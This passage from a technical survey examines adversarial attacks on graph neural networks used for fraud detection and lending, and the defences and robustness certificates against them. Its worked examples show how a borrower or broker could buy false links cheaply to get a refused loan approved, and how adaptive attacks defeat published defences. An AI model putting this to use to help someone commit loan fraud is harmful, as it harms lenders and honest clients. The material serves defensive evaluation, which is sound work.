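where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the ordinary prediction error. The $\alpha$ term penalises dense graphs, the $\beta$ term penalises links between fraudulent nodes ($y=1$) and normal ones ($y=0$), and the $\gamma$ term limits the total change. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.0005 and $\gamma$ to 0.1. The $\beta$ term has the same form as SA-GNN's penalty on dissimilar ratings, but here the links can change, so training can reduce it.

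The tests of GLSGNN used two graphs. One has 13,643 medical insurance claims, 5,141 of them fraudulent, and 89,218 links between claims that share a provider or a patient within a certain period. The other has 11,944 Amazon reviewers, 821 of them fraudulent, and about 4.4 million links between people who reviewed the same products, gave the same ratings or wrote similar reviews.

The simulated attack poisons the training data by changing the features and links of up to 25% of the fraudulent nodes, chosen at random. For the claims, it replaces figures that a fraudster might control, such as the reimbursement or the deductible, with random values from the middle fifth of the range for normal claims. It also replaces the claim's provider with that of a random normal claim, which gives the fraudulent claim new neighbours. For the reviewers, it alters random features and adds false links directly.

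The table shows the ROC AUC of several models without an attack and at the 25% rate. RT-GCN is another published defence, and GCN and GAT have no defence.

| Model | Insurance claims | Amazon reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| GLSGNN | 0.730 → 0.733 | 0.967 → 0.965 |
| GAT | 0.688 → 0.686 | 0.916 → 0.883 |
| GCN | 0.694 → 0.646 | 0.830 → 0.824 |
| RGCN | 0.610 → 0.557 | 0.827 → 0.815 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.571 → 0.619 | 0.791 → 0.791 |
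| RT-GCN | 0.534 → 0.535 | 0.976 → 0.966 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that GLSGNN is accurate and stable. It was clearly the most accurate model on the claims. On the reviewers, it had the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) at every attack rate, although RT-GCN had a higher ROC AUC at four of the six rates.

The evidence for stability is weak, because the attack barely hurt some unprotected models. GLSGNN is built on a GAT, and the plain GAT lost only 0.002 on the claims. The results also seem noisy. Pro-GNN improved by almost 0.05 under attack, and the GCN's ROC AUC on the claims was 0.643 at a 5% attack rate but 0.696 at 10%. The fraudsters chose their new links at random, so the study doesn't show how GLSGNN would perform against planned ones.

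The paper also compares GLSGNN with nine fraud detectors, but only on unaltered data. GLSGNN had the highest ROC AUC on both graphs, leading by 0.04 on the claims graph and by less than 0.001 on the reviewer graph. Removing the SVD part reduced its ROC AUC by 4.6%, and removing the three extra penalties reduced it by 2.9%.

A lender would have two problems with this design. The $\beta$ term needs labels, and a new applicant has none because nobody knows yet whether he will repay, so the term can't identify his false links. The formula sums over all nodes, but the paper doesn't explain which labels it uses for nodes the model has not yet classified. The tables $U$ and $V$ also grow with the square of the number of nodes. Each has about 186 million entries for the insurance claims and would have $10^{16}$ for a bank with 100 million clients.

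### Giving doubtful links less weight

GNNGuard compares clients by the descriptions that the GNN has computed for them so far, and repeats this in every layer. If $h_i$ is client $i$'s current description, the similarity of two linked clients and the weight of their link are

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases}\cos(h_i,h_j) & \text{if this is at least } 0.1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_l s_{il}}$$

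The cosine similarity of two descriptions is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose a client has two real neighbours with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6. A false neighbour with a similarity of 0.05 falls below the cut-off and gets no weight, so the real ones get 0.6 and 0.4. If the attacker chooses a false neighbour with a similarity of 0.5 instead, it gets a weight of 0.25. GNNGuard's published code then replaces each weight $w$ with $e^w$, which narrows the differences. The false neighbour now has about 31% of the three neighbours' total weight, nearly the third it would have in a plain average. GNNGuard therefore gives strong protection against false links below the cut-off but little against those above it.

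RGCN represents each client by a mean and a variance for every feature. It multiplies each feature by $e^{-\gamma v}$, where $v$ is the feature's variance and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma=1$, a feature with variance 0.1 keeps about 90% of its strength and one with variance 2 keeps about 14%. This is meant to reduce the influence of attacked nodes, which are expected to have high variances. A false neighbour with an ordinary record might have low variances, and RGCN would then weight its features like those of any other client.

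CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, the fraud detectors that Choi and colleagues attacked with MonTi, learn which neighbours to use. CARE-GNN uses each node's own features to roughly estimate how likely it is to be fraudulent, then keeps the neighbours whose estimates are closest to the node's own. If a borrower's own record suggests a 70% risk of default, a similar rule would keep a neighbour at 60% before one at 5%, so a purchased link to an excellent payer would probably have no effect. PC-GNN also selects neighbours by a learned distance, and samples more of the rare fraudulent nodes so that the honest majority doesn't dominate training.

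This rule needs a good first estimate, which is hard to make for a borrower with almost no record. It can also fail when the attacker designs the neighbours, as CARE-GNN failed against the MonTi attack on the news graph.

### Using a median instead of a mean

Suppose a client of the hypothetical lender described earlier has four real neighbours with risk signals of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and adds a false link to a fifth with a signal of 0. The client's predicted chance of default would fall from 65% to 52% if the lender's model uses the mean of the signals, but only to 60% if it uses the median.

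A median is hard to train with, because it depends on only one or two neighbours at a time. The soft median, which Geisler and colleagues introduced, instead weights each neighbour by how close he is to the median. For a single signal, the weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|x_j-\text{median}|}{T}\right)$$

A small $T$ gives nearly all the weight to the neighbours closest to the median, and a very large $T$ gives the plain mean. With $T=0.2$, the false neighbour gets about 2% of the weight and the result is 0.62. The full model, Soft-Median-GDC, first replaces each client's links with weighted links to at most 64 nearby clients, so a false link can also change which clients are included in the weighted average.

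The method relies on most neighbours being real. If the client adds four false neighbours instead of one, the median falls to 0.25, lower than the mean of 0.325, so the defence makes the attack more effective. If a borrower has only one real neighbour, a single false neighbour makes up half of the group. In DGraph, where users have just over two neighbours on average, a median would often give little protection.

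The median can also hide real risk. If a firm has four sound trading partners with risk scores of 0.1 and one failing partner with a score of 0.9, the mean is 0.26 but the median is only 0.1. That is far too optimistic if the failing partner buys half of the firm's output. Weighting the median by trade volume would help in this case.

### Training on altered graphs

Adversarial training looks for model weights that work well even after the worst permitted change to the graph:

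$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde{G}\in\mathcal{B}(G)}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, y_i\big)$$

$\mathcal{B}(G)$ is the set of graphs that the attacker can make from $G$ within their budget, and $\ell$ is the error for one client. In practice, the program attacks the current model at each step and then trains it on the altered graph.

Suppose a lender can choose between two models. One relies on links and misjudges 10% of clients on the real graph but 40% after the worst permitted attack. The other uses only clients' own records and misjudges 15% in both cases. Ordinary training would choose the first model, but adversarial training would choose the second because it makes fewer errors under attack. Adversarial training therefore needs a realistic limit on what the attacker can change. If the limit is too loose, the model learns to ignore useful links.

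In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found a flaw in the tests behind promising early results for GNNs, including those of Xu and colleagues. The training graph already contained the test nodes, without their labels. A model could therefore withstand every attack by memorising this graph and using it in place of any altered one, even if it had learned nothing about false links.

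Most of the improvement that Xu and colleagues reported came from self-training, in which one model uses the original graph to predict the missing labels and a second model is trained on those predictions. Without self-training, adversarial training sometimes made a GCN less robust. Gosch and colleagues combined both methods with a flexible enough GNN and achieved almost perfect robustness on Cora, because the model had memorised the predicted labels.

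Their remedy was to leave all validation and test nodes out of the graph until training was over. A lender scoring new applicants is in the same position. They also replaced the GCN, which has a fixed way of spreading data, with models such as GPR-GNN:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k L^k H\right)$$

In GPR-GNN, $H$ holds predictions from each node's own data, $L^k$ spreads them over $k$ steps, and training sets the weights $\gamma_k$. The model's accuracy collapsed on Cora in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, so learning these weights is not enough to defend it. However, adversarial training can adjust the weights.

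The last change was to limit how many links the attacker can alter at each node. An attacker who can alter 5% of all links in Cora-ML can make hundreds of changes, while most nodes have fewer than three links, so he can replace all of a node's neighbours. Gosch and colleagues developed LR-BCD, which adds a limit for each node to the block-by-block search PR-BCD, usually half of the node's links. On a small social network, a GPR-GNN trained against attacks without this limit learned to ignore almost all links, while one trained with it still used them.

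The table shows accuracy on Citeseer when an LR-BCD attack changed up to 25% of the links. The attacker had full knowledge of each model, including its defence.

| Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| GPR-GNN | 74.2% | 50.8% |
| Soft median | 72.9% | 61.5% |
| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8% | 56.2% |
| GPR-GNN, adversarial training | 73.7% | 70.1% |

These figures are averages over three divisions of the data, with standard errors of a few points. A GPR-GNN trained against PR-BCD still reached 68.5% under the LR-BCD attack, so the protection isn't limited to the attack used in training, though the two attacks are closely related. Accuracy under attack also improved on graphs where unlike nodes connect. On one of these, Squirrel, adversarial training with LR-BCD raised accuracy under attack from 28.4% to 33.8% but reduced accuracy without an attack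 from 40.0% to 37.8%.

These results all concern evasion, where links are falsified after the model is trained. If the training data already contains false links, adversarial training starts from the wrong graph and could even reinforce them. Heijmans and colleagues got mixed results on payment graphs, which is another reason not to expect the Citeseer result everywhere.

### What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

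Most published defences were tested against attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), by Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, instead tested defences against an attacker who knew everything about them. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven well-known ones: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND, which randomly deletes nodes' data during training and rewards consistent predictions. They left out adversarial training, partly because attacking it would have taken too much computation.

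Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted the attack to each defence:

- Against Jaccard-GCN, the attacker considers only links that the filter would keep. This took about half an hour to develop.
- Against SVD-GCN, the attacker favours links that fit the strongest patterns. This took three days.
- Against GNNGuard, the search ignores the 0.1 cut-off so that every possible link has a usable gradient. The final test restores it.
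- Against Pro-GNN, the first attacks worked only if the model retrained from the same random starting weights. Planning against several models with different starting weights solved the problem.
- Against RGCN, an ordinary gradient attack on the model itself was enough.

They ran these attacks on Cora-ML and Citeseer, as both evasion and poisoning, after first tuning every defence and the unprotected GCN to be as robust as possible. For attacks on the whole graph, they measured how far accuracy stayed above that of a network without links, over a range of budgets. Once accuracy falls to that level, the user would do better to discard the links. For attacks on single nodes, they used 120 targets in each of five data splits, each target with one to 25 links.

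Attacks planned against each defence lowered measured robustness by 40% on average, compared with attacks planned on a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than the unprotected GCN against attacks on the whole graph, and most of the others made little difference. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the links. GRAND and the soft median kept some of their advantage in some tests, though less than their designers had reported. When an attack targeted a single node, the number of link changes it needed to succeed was usually proportional to the node's degree, as the formula for a plain average would suggest.

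These results give only an upper limit on robustness because the attacks were found by approximate search. The GCN's figure is probably more reliable, since many researchers have already tried to attack that model. Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft median. These three defences might therefore work better against a borrower who can only add transfers, but the study didn't test this.

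### Evaluations from 2026

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight defences. They argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair because researchers often tuned one method more carefully than another, or chose too few highly connected targets, which are harder to attack. Each of their experiments uses 50 targets, including the ten with the most links and the ten with the fewest.

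GNNGuard made attacks that each changed a single link after training less successful. On Cora, these attacks succeeded on 13% to 32% of targets against a GCN, depending on the attack, but on only 6% to 8% against GNNGuard. On Citeseer, the ranges were 15% to 35% and 3% to 5%. However, the attacker planned these changes on a fixed substitute model, and Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence. They consider it more realistic that neither side knows the other's method.

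They also report that PR-BCD was only marginally stronger when it attacked the real model directly. This is consistent with the 2022 study, because direct access helps little if a cut-off keeps the search from finding the useful links. GNNGuard may protect well against a borrower who doesn't know about it, but much less well against a broker who has worked out what the lender filters.

*GPromptShield* (2026) explains that if a defence relies on one property to distinguish false links from real ones, an attacker can choose false links that match real ones on that property. The paper describes an alternative by Li and colleagues, who train a detector on links generated by an attack and delete links that look foreign to the original graph. The detector uses more than one property but still depends on its training examples.

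Some newer work includes adaptive tests. *RGDM* (2026) generates extra graph structures to train another robust model, SG-GSR. In one test, Metattack changed 25% of the links in the final training graph, after RGDM had added the generated structures. RGDM still improved SG-GSR's accuracy by a statistically significant amount on every dataset. *RGDM* cautions that this supports robustness only to the attacks tested, at that budget. A borrower couldn't alter the generated structures directly, so in this respect the test favours the attacker.

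### What do honest clients lose?

The examples of Vera and her mother, the married couple, and the firm with a failing customer show how a defence can discard real information. Real ties between unlike people are common: parents support students, large companies buy from small suppliers, and new immigrants get help from established residents. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), a survey of twelve fields, concludes that links between unlike nodes cause problems for the same GNNs almost everywhere. A filter that assumes linked clients are similar adds to this problem. Discarding real links most affects clients with short records, because their scores benefit most from links.

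A defended model can also react too little when a client's situation really changes. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, call this over-robustness. They compare a model $f$ with a reference model $g$ that gives the best possible answer. If both agree on the original graph $G$, then $f$ is over-robust for client $v$ on a changed graph $\tilde{G}$ when

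$$g(\tilde{G})_v \ne g(G)_v \quad\text{but}\quad f(\tilde{G})_v = f(G)_v$$

In other words, the right answer has changed and the model's answer hasn't.

The best answer is unknown for real data, so the paper uses artificial graphs generated by a known rule. Each node belongs to one of two equally common classes and has data typical of its class. Two nodes connect with probability $p$ if they belong to the same class and $q$ if they don't. If $p$ is 0.63% and $q$ is 0.15%, as estimated from Cora, and the classes are "risky" and "safe", each new link to a known safe client divides the odds that a client is risky by about 4.2. Odds of 5 to 1 fall to about 1.2 to 1 after one such link and about 0.3 to 1 after two. A model that still calls this client risky after two new links is over-robust.

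Gosch and colleagues found that all the GNNs they tested were over-robust on these graphs, and they saw similar patterns in real graphs. For most nodes, commonly used budgets allow many changes that alter the correct answer. Much of what earlier studies counted as robustness was therefore a failure to respond to real changes. Using other nodes' known labels in the prediction reduced over-robustness significantly without making the model less accurate or easier to attack. In lending, those labels would be past repayments and defaults.

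They also prove that, for a newly added node, a model can in principle reach the highest possible accuracy without either weakness. But the reference model treats every link as genuine. If our client had bought his two links from strangers, it would still classify him as safe, although his chance of repaying hadn't changed. To tell bought links from genuine ones, a lender would need other evidence, such as a contract or a long payment history.

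The table compares the defences. None of the tests in it used false links between a lender's clients to attack a default model.

| Defence | What it assumes | Tested on | Adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Real neighbours have similar records | Citation graphs | Yes, and easy to get around |
| SVD-GCN | Real links form a few strong patterns | Citation graphs | Yes, with the worst result of seven defences |
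| Pro-GNN | Few links, few patterns, similar neighbours | Citation graphs, insurance claims, reviewers | Yes, on citation graphs only |
| GLSGNN | Few links, mostly within the same class | Insurance claims, reviewers | No, only random changes |
| GNNGuard, RGCN | False neighbours look unlike the client, or uncertain | Citation graphs; RGCN also on claims and reviewers | Yes, on citation graphs only |
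| CARE-GNN, PC-GNN | A first estimate can identify relevant neighbours | News, reviews, insurance claims | Partly: one attack on CARE-GNN used another CARE-GNN for planning |
| Soft median | Most neighbours are real | Citation graphs | Yes, and it kept some advantage |
| Adversarial training | Real attacks resemble those used in training | Citation and other public graphs, simulated payments | Yes, with strong results on Citeseer and mixed ones on payments |

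## Can a score be guaranteed against link changes?

Defences that pass every known attack can still fail against a new one. A robustness certificate is a proof, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Let $\mathcal{B}(G)$ be the set of all graphs that an attacker can make from the graph $G$ within a stated budget. A model $f$ has a certificate for client $v$ if

$$f(\tilde{G})_v = f(G)_v \quad \text{for every } \tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)$$

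A certificate that covers changes to two links doesn't cover changes to three. The certified prediction can also be wrong, because the proof shows only that it stays the same. Because it stays the same after genuine changes too, a certified model can be over-robust, meaning that it ignores changes that should alter its prediction. Most certificates cover only the predicted class, such as "approve" or "refuse", so a lender that sets interest rates by the exact score would need a limit on how far the score can move. Many also apply only when the attacker changes the graph after training, so they don't cover poisoning.

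### Voting over random copies of the graph

Randomised smoothing can add a certificate to any GNN. A program makes many copies of the graph, and in each copy it deletes each existing link with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing link with probability $p_+$. The GNN classifies the client in each copy, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. If an attacker changes only a few links, many random copies of the altered graph could just as well have come from the original. The proof assumes that the GNN gives the attacker's preferred answer on all the other copies and checks whether that answer would then be the most common.

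Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give the attacker separate budgets of $r_a$ added and $r_d$ deleted links. Suppose that a lender's program deletes each link with probability 0.8 and adds none, and that the GNN refuses a certain client in 95% of the copies. The client then adds $r_a$ links. A copy of the new graph loses all of them with probability $0.8^{r_a}$. Such copies are no different from copies of the original graph, so 95% of them still lead to a refusal. The total share of refusals is therefore at least

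$$0.95 \times 0.8^{r_a}$$

This is 76% for one added link, 61% for two and 49% for three. The certificate covers two added links, because a third could in theory overturn the majority.

Now suppose that the client deletes $r_d$ links instead. By chance, a share $0.8^{r_d}$ of the original copies already lacked all of these links, and those copies look exactly like copies of the altered graph. Only 5% of all the original copies led to an approval. Even if all of these approvals came from the copies without the links, the share of refusals after the deletion is at least

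$$1 - \frac{0.05}{0.8^{r_d}}$$

This is 53% for ten deleted links and 42% for eleven, so the same vote certifies ten deletions but only two additions. Even a unanimous vote would certify only three additions with this noise, since $0.8^4$ is about 41%.

The program must estimate the 95% from a finite number of copies. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies per certificate and a confidence level of 99%. A lender that certified 100,000 scores at that level should allow for up to about 1,000 false certificates.

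### Why additions are harder to certify

To certify more additions, the program has to add random links to the copies. In a sparse graph, where most pairs of nodes have no link, these soon far outnumber the real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that $p_+=0.01$ would add about 28 random links per node to Cora-ML, where the average node has about six links. One of their experiments therefore used $p_+=0.00002$. In a bank's graph of 100 million clients, even that would give each client about 2,000 random links, compared with about 100 real ones. Additions are also hard to certify because, when a node has few links, a few added links to nodes of another class really can change its prediction.

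In their experiments with node data from Cora-ML, the attacker adds or deletes words in the list of words each paper contains. With $p_-=0.8$ and no random additions, the certificate covered 18.7 deletions or 2.1 additions for the average paper. With $p_+=0.01$, it covered 12.7 deletions or 4.9 additions. An older method that used a single probability of 0.1 for both covered 2.0 of either.

They obtained weaker certificates for links than for words and concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to link changes. Certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, or about 0.54 seconds per node. Noise in the word lists changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, but random link changes reduced accuracy more as their probability rose.

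A certificate against deletions may be useful to a lender because, as Bojchevski and colleagues point out, the graph may already contain false links when the program receives it. The true graph is then the observed graph with some links deleted. If 95% of the copies in the example had led to an approval, the lender would know that the smoothed model would still have approved the client if any ten of the observed links had been deleted. The approval therefore can't depend on false links if there are at most ten of them and the client has not also hidden real ones.

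This protection comes partly from ignoring links. With $p_-=0.8$, a client with four links has none in 41% of the copies, so his neighbours have much less influence on his score than in an ordinary GNN.

### Checking every permitted change

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* presents GNNEV, a program that checks a trained GNN as it is, without noise or voting, so it does not reduce the GNN's accuracy.

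GNNEV turns the question into a set of equations and inequalities. Each link that the attacker may change has a variable that equals 1 if the link is changed and 0 otherwise. The sum of these variables can't exceed the budget. Other equations reproduce the GNN's calculations layer by layer, and a last condition requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. A standard solver then looks for values that satisfy all of these conditions. Any solution is a working attack, and a proof that none exists certifies the prediction. By contrast, when smoothing fails to certify a prediction, the lender doesn't learn whether a harmful change exists.

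The solver doesn't have to try every combination. Suppose the invented lender from earlier refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, and a refused client has nine neighbours, all with a risk signal of 0.6. No new neighbour can have a signal below 0, so one added link can't bring the average below 0.54 or the predicted chance of default below 54%. This calculation rules out millions of possible neighbours. Two added links could bring the prediction down to 49%, so the solver would have to check whether two suitable clients exist.

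GNNEV uses such limits to reduce computation. It first checks only the GNN's last layer, using limits on the values the earlier layers could output. If no attack is possible even within these generous limits, it stops. Otherwise, it adds the equations for the previous layer and checks again.

GNNEV handles sum, maximum and mean aggregation, as well as changes to node data. SCIP-MPNN, the most similar earlier verifier, handled only sum aggregation and deleted links. According to the GNNEV paper, a newer verifier, ROBLIGHT, is faster but covers only link changes.

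### What GNNEV found on fraud graphs

The tests used three-layer GNNs on two fraud graphs, one of 11,944 Amazon reviewers and one of 45,954 Yelp reviews. From each graph, the researchers chose 1,000 correctly classified nodes with between 2 and 200 other nodes within three steps. GNNEV had up to 300 seconds per node on one processor core. The attacker could remove any existing link in the deletion tests, but in the addition tests could add links only from a small preselected set, with one randomly chosen missing link for each node. GNNEV finished every addition test within the time limit, but those tests covered very few of the links that a real attacker could add.

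GNNs with mean aggregation were the most vulnerable to both additions and deletions on Amazon, and to deletions on the citation graphs Cora and CiteSeer, but they did not stand out on Yelp. On Cora with two deletions allowed, GNNEV certified about 44% of the predictions for the mean and about 72% for both the sum and the maximum, calculated from the paper's counts. The average time per node was 8 seconds for the sum, 20 for the maximum and 32 for the mean. On most of the graphs and models, nodes that lost their certificate did so within three changes.

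The paper's most striking figure concerns node data, not links. When one attribute could take any value between its lowest and highest in the data, the prediction could change in up to 75.8% of the tests. That figure is for the most damaging attribute, on the sampled nodes of the fraud graphs, with mean aggregation. It doesn't show that three quarters of fraudsters could escape detection by changing one fact about themselves, because GNNEV's equations allow an attribute to vary at every node within three steps of the target, and the paper doesn't say that this test restricted the change to the target.

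In a narrower test on Amazon, changing only the length of usernames, to between 1 and 10, altered 29.1% of the predictions. Usernames are easy to change, so this attack is more realistic than most.

### False links in the training data

The usual way to certify a prediction against poisoning is to divide the training data among many models. A fixed rule assigns each link to one of $k$ groups, a separate GNN learns from each group, and the GNNs vote. One added or deleted link affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 500 of 800 GNNs vote "refuse" and 300 vote "approve", 99 false links can at most narrow the result to 401 to 399.

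Each GNN gets very few links. Cora-ML has 7,981 links, so each of 800 groups has about ten for 2,810 papers. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to fix this with a method called ST-GPA. In each group, a first GNN predicts the nodes' classes. The method then adds synthetic links between nodes that this GNN confidently places in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the enlarged graph. The proof still holds because the synthetic links depend only on that group's data.

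With 800 groups, no certificate can cover more than 400 changes, about 5% of the links in Cora-ML. ST-GPA's accuracy without an attack was typically between 70% and 80%. False links can't affect a network that doesn't use links, and such a network was 74.0% accurate on Cora-ML, while an ordinary GCN reached 78.8%. The certificate is therefore worth having only if ST-GPA is more accurate than the network without links, which leaves a range of about five points up to the GCN's accuracy. On PubMed, the range was wider, from 73.1% to 83.7%.

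Training on one group of links took 1.9 seconds for Cora-ML and 9.3 seconds for PubMed when the program added as many synthetic links as the original graph had. At that rate, 800 groups take about 25 minutes and two hours. The experiments often used more synthetic links, which made training slower. Gosch and colleagues report that this step doesn't scale well to a graph of 169,343 papers. Their separate certificate against false labels does scale to that size, because it needs no synthetic links.

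ST-GPA's proof also assumes that the nodes' data is genuine, but a borrower could falsify his own. The method assigns each link to a group according to the data of the two nodes it joins, so if a client with 100 links misstates his income, all of those links could move to other groups.

### New accounts

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks with Arbitrary Perturbations* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of change with a similar vote. In one version of its method, PGNNCert, a new node uses one unit of the budget for each of its links, so five new accounts with four links each would use 20 units. Changing the data of an existing node uses as many units as the node has links.

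Gosch and colleagues dispute part of this. They argue that the guarantee against changed node data doesn't work when the task is to classify nodes, because every node's data appears in every group. They also reran PGNNCert with 60 groups, the most its code could handle in memory. On every dataset they tried, its certified accuracy under link changes was lower than that of a neural network that doesn't use links, so a lender would get a stronger guarantee by leaving the links out.

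Other certificates against new nodes use smoothing, including *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023). *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) certifies many targets together. If a ring of 50 borrowers can open ten accounts in total, separate certificates assume that each borrower could make the best use of all ten. A collective certificate gives a maximum for how many of the 50 predictions the same ten accounts can change. The paper's certificate covers only changes after training, and allows each new node any data but only a limited number of links. Allowing any data is probably too pessimistic for a bank, where a new client can't simply invent a payment history.

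### Does any of this work for millions of clients?

The table compares the four methods for which there are enough details.

| Method | Largest graph in the link tests above | Link changes covered | Running time | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Cora-ML, 2,810 nodes | 2 additions or 10 deletions in the example | 0.54 seconds per node | Falls as link noise rises |
| GNNEV | Yelp, 45,954 nodes, but at most 200 near each target | Up to 50 deletions on Cora | 8 to 32 seconds per node on Cora with two deletions | Unchanged |
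| PGNNCert | Citation graphs | At most 30 with 60 groups | No comparable figure | Under link changes, below a network without links |
| ST-GPA | PubMed, 19,717 nodes | At most 400 with 800 groups | At least 25 minutes for Cora-ML and two hours for PubMed | About 70% to 80% |

None of these tests used a client graph, and PubMed is about 5,000 times smaller than the transfer graph behind EWS-GCN. The certificates against poisoning are furthest from practical use at a bank, because every false link in the training data counts towards the same limit. If one in 10,000 of a bank's 100 million clients added a single false transfer, a certificate covering those 10,000 links would need at least 20,000 groups. Each group would have about 500,000 of the bank's 10 billion links, so nearly all clients would have no links in any given group.

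Certificates for changes after training look more promising, because a GNN with two rounds of aggregation uses only data within two steps of the applicant. A lender could certify one applicant's neighbourhood at a time instead of the whole graph. GNNEV already restricts its equations to the target's neighbourhood, but none of these studies tested this approach on loan applicants.

Guaranteeing a score would probably be easiest when the links are emergency contacts, as in DGraph. Users in DGraph have just over two neighbours on average, so most two-step neighbourhoods should be well within the 200 nodes that GNNEV handled. In the bank's transfer graph, two steps can bring in thousands of clients. GNNEV would also need changes to handle EWS-GCN's learned link weights and recurrent units.

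Added links are a problem even in a small neighbourhood, because the new neighbour could be any other client and would add his own neighbours too. The lender could certify the score only against links to a shortlist of plausible partners, but the guarantee would not cover links to anyone else. It could also assume the most favourable neighbour possible, as in the example with nine neighbours. That would cover links to any client, but many applicants with few links would get no certificate.

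Smoothing with deletions avoids this problem, since the lender only has to test whether an approval depends on links that are already there. If 96% of 10,000 random copies of the neighbourhood led to an approval, the lender could be 99% confident that the true share was above 95%, which is enough for the ten deletions in the example. This takes 10,000 small predictions per applicant, which may be practical for a loan decision. The lender would still have to measure how much accuracy the model loses when most of the links are missing.

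## How should a lender test and control a model that uses links?

A lender needs to know how little a refused applicant could spend on falsifying links to get approved. Most attack studies measure an attack by the number of links it changes, although some links cost much more to falsify than others. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, instead give each change a price. Their models use tabular data without links, but a lender could apply the same method to a client graph.

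The attacker's profit $u$ is what a successful attack is worth to him, $g$, minus the cost $c_j$ of every change he makes:

$$u = g - \sum_j c_j$$

He goes ahead only if $u$ is at least $\tau$, the smallest profit he would accept. For a model that uses links, the test could work as follows:

1. List the links that an applicant could add, hide or redirect before applying, leaving out past transfers.
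2. Price each change, including fees, payments to the other person and the cost of tying up money. Where the price is uncertain, use the lowest plausible one.
3. For each refused applicant, search for the cheapest set of changes that leads to an approval.
4. Compare that cost with what the loan is worth to the applicant.
5. Report the share of refused applicants who could make a profit, with a separate figure for those who have few links.

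For the third step, Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search that repeatedly picks the change that improves the score most for each dollar it costs. The search needs only the model's scores, not its gradients, so it also works on decision trees. This means a lender can test the final score used to decide the loan, even if a GNN supplies only part of it.

On a set of online payments, at least half of the attacks that the greedy search found were the cheapest possible. The average attack cost 1.8 times the minimum, but a few cost over 100 times the minimum. So if the greedy search finds only expensive attacks for an applicant, the lender should repeat the search with a more thorough method.

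### An example with prices

Lena wants to borrow $5,000 from the invented lender, which refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%. Its model uses the plain average of her neighbours' risk signals, and she needs an average of 0.5 or less. Her four neighbours have signals of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, so the average is 0.7, and her predicted chance of default is 69%. She can't remove any of these links, but she can add new ones.

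| New neighbour | Risk signal | Number available | Cost per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance | 0.4 | 2 | $20 |
| Friend | 0.2 | 2 | $60 |
| Stranger who sells links | 0 | No limit | $300 |

Her neighbours' signals add up to 2.8, which is 0.8 too much for four neighbours. Each acquaintance reduces this excess by 0.1, each friend by 0.3 and each stranger by 0.5. The cheapest solution is to add both acquaintances and both friends for $160, which brings the average to exactly 0.5. The greedy search finds this solution too. Lena could also succeed with two new links, to a friend and a stranger, but that would cost $360. A test that looked for the smallest number of links would therefore overestimate the cost of an attack.

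If Lena plans to disappear with the money, the loan is worth $5,000 to her, and her profit after the $160 cost of the attack is $4,840. If she plans to repay, the loan is worth perhaps the $400 in interest she would save by avoiding a more expensive lender, and her profit is $240. If a new control made every false link ten times as expensive, the attack would cost $1,600. That is too much for a borrower who plans to repay, but a thief would still make $3,400.

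Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting what the thief can expect to lose by getting caught. If there is a 30% chance that the lender notices and refuses the loan, the thief's expected gain falls to $3,500, which still leaves an expected profit of $3,340 at the original prices.

Adding up prices can also overestimate the cost for a group. If a broker pays two strangers $300 each for the use of their accounts and links 30 applicants to both, the cost is $20 per applicant. Two such links would be enough for Lena. The lender should run a second test in which applicants share neighbours.

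### Results on loans and payments

Kireev and colleagues tested their method on about 300,000 applications from Home Credit, the lender whose data Yang and Vasistha also used. They selected 33 facts about each applicant and assumed that an attacker could change 28 of them. The prices are rough estimates for illustration.

| Change | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Email details, or the day or hour of the application | $0.10 |
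| $1 of extra income | $1 |
| Phone details | $10 |
| Ownership of a car or home, or details of employment | $100 |
| Education or family status | $1,000 |
| Halving the gap between an outside credit score and its maximum | $10,000 |

The last price is for piggybacking, in which a borrower pays to share a reliable payer's credit history. If the score runs from 0 to 1 and starts at $x$, then after $n$ purchases it is

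$$x' = 1 - \frac{1-x}{2^n}$$

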